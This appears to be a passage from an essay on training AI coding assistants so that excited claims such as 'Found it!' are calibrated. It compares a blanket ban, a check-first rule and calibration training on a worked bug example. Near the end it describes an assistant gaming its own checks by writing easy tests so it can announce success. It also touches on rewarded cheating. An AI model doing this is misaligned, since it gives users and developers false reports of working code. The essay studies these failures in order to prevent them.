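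This is only an analogy, since cheating was rewarded and an exclamation in a trace may not be. But cleaning up traces has little benefit. According to the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI shows users at most a summary of its models' hidden reasoning, so excited words in it are unlikely to mislead them. Ozaki and colleagues also found that banning phrases from traces sometimes reduced accuracy sharply. On balance, the evidence favours leaving traces alone and applying any rule to final answers, as DeepSeek did when it scored R1's helpfulness on the final summary. Such a rule might still affect traces, because the same model writes both.

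Users also want different tones. ChatGPT already lets people adjust its warmth and use of emojis. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether six models could choose which of two answers suited a particular user. They created user profiles that combined values taken from a survey with preferences about length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth.

The best model chose correctly 42% of the time with no profile and about 75% with the full profile. With only the relevant preferences, accuracy was above 99%, partly because Ghate and colleagues had kept only conversations in which a strong model chose perfectly under the same condition. Without instructions, the models tended to favor long, confident answers. When a user's values and preferred style pointed to different answers, the models tended to choose the one that matched the style.

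Personalised tone therefore seems possible, but with today's reward models, a request for confident language could easily become a preference for confident claims. The study can't show how often this would produce errors, because its questions were about values and had no right answers. The objection is a good reason to reject a single tone for everyone, but it doesn't justify unearned excitement, since a person who likes cheerful answers presumably still wants to know whether the test passed. A model can be enthusiastic about Diffie–Hellman for one user and dry for another while giving both the same probability that its code works.

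The last objection is that excited wording might reflect a real state inside the model, and that training against it would teach the model to conceal that state. Askell and colleagues write in Anthropic's constitution for Claude that they want to avoid Claude systematically masking internal states, and the emotion research found internal patterns that influence what the model writes.

However, those experiments also showed that the patterns and the wording don't always match, and researchers still disagree about whether models can report their own states. The objection therefore has some force against a blanket ban, but much less against a check-first rule. Under that rule, a model could still write "This looks promising" before checking, since that expresses a positive reaction without claiming that the bug is fixed. It would have to check before writing "Found it!", which is a claim about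 the code and can be false whatever the model's internal state.

### One bug under three policies

A coding assistant is working on a program that crashes on the last day of each month. It suspects the code that reads dates and has changed one line. Suppose fixes like this are right 60% of the time and the stakes are the same as before, with b = 1 and c = 4.

Before any test, an announcement would lose 1 point on average. The assistant then runs a test that reproduces the original crash. Suppose this test passes for 95% of right fixes and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 fixes, 57 right ones and 8 wrong ones would pass, so a fix that passes has an 88% chance of being right. An announcement after a pass would gain about 0.4 points on average.

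With a weaker test that 60% of wrong fixes also passed, 57 right and 24 wrong fixes would pass, so a fix that passed would have only a 70% chance of being right. Announcing it would still lose about 0.5 points, even though it had passed a test. To raise the chance of being right from 60% to the 80% threshold, right fixes have to pass the test at least 2.7 times as often as wrong ones.

| Policy | Before the test | After the stronger test passes | Main weakness |
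|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket ban | "The date code causes the crash." | "The date code caused the crash." | The reader can't tell which claim has a test behind it |
| Check-first rule | "The date code may cause the crash. The next step is to run the failing test." | "Found it! The date code skipped the last day, and the failing test now passes." | A weak test can license a false announcement |
| Calibration training | "Found it! The date code causes the crash (60% confident)." | "Found it! The date code caused the crash (88% confident)." | The reader may notice the exclamation and ignore the number |

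A blanket ban also gives the assistant no reason to run the test, although a reward for correct code might give it one. A check-first rule does give it a reason, because the assistant benefits from an announcement only if it has run a check.

Calibration training also rewards checking. Without the test, the assistant can honestly state 60% confidence and earn an average reward of 0.36. With the stronger test, it would state 88% after a pass and about 9% after a failure. Its average reward would rise to about 0.50, even if it never repaired the fixes that failed. It would earn more if it used the failures to find the real bug.

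A developer could combine the two by rewarding calibrated confidence and allowing "Found it!" in the final report only after a relevant test. For this bug, the model would output a plain "60% confident" before the test and "Found it!" with "88% confident" after it. This would address the main weakness of calibration training in the table, because "Found it!" would no longer appear with low confidence.

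The combination would still depend on the quality of the test. An assistant that gains from announcing success also gains from writing an easy test, and the reported 88% would be too high if the test was weaker than the assistant assumed. The plugin in Yang and colleagues' study passed a test that was too narrow and then failed in real use. A better rule would require a test that failed before the change and passed after it, preferably one the assistant didn't write.
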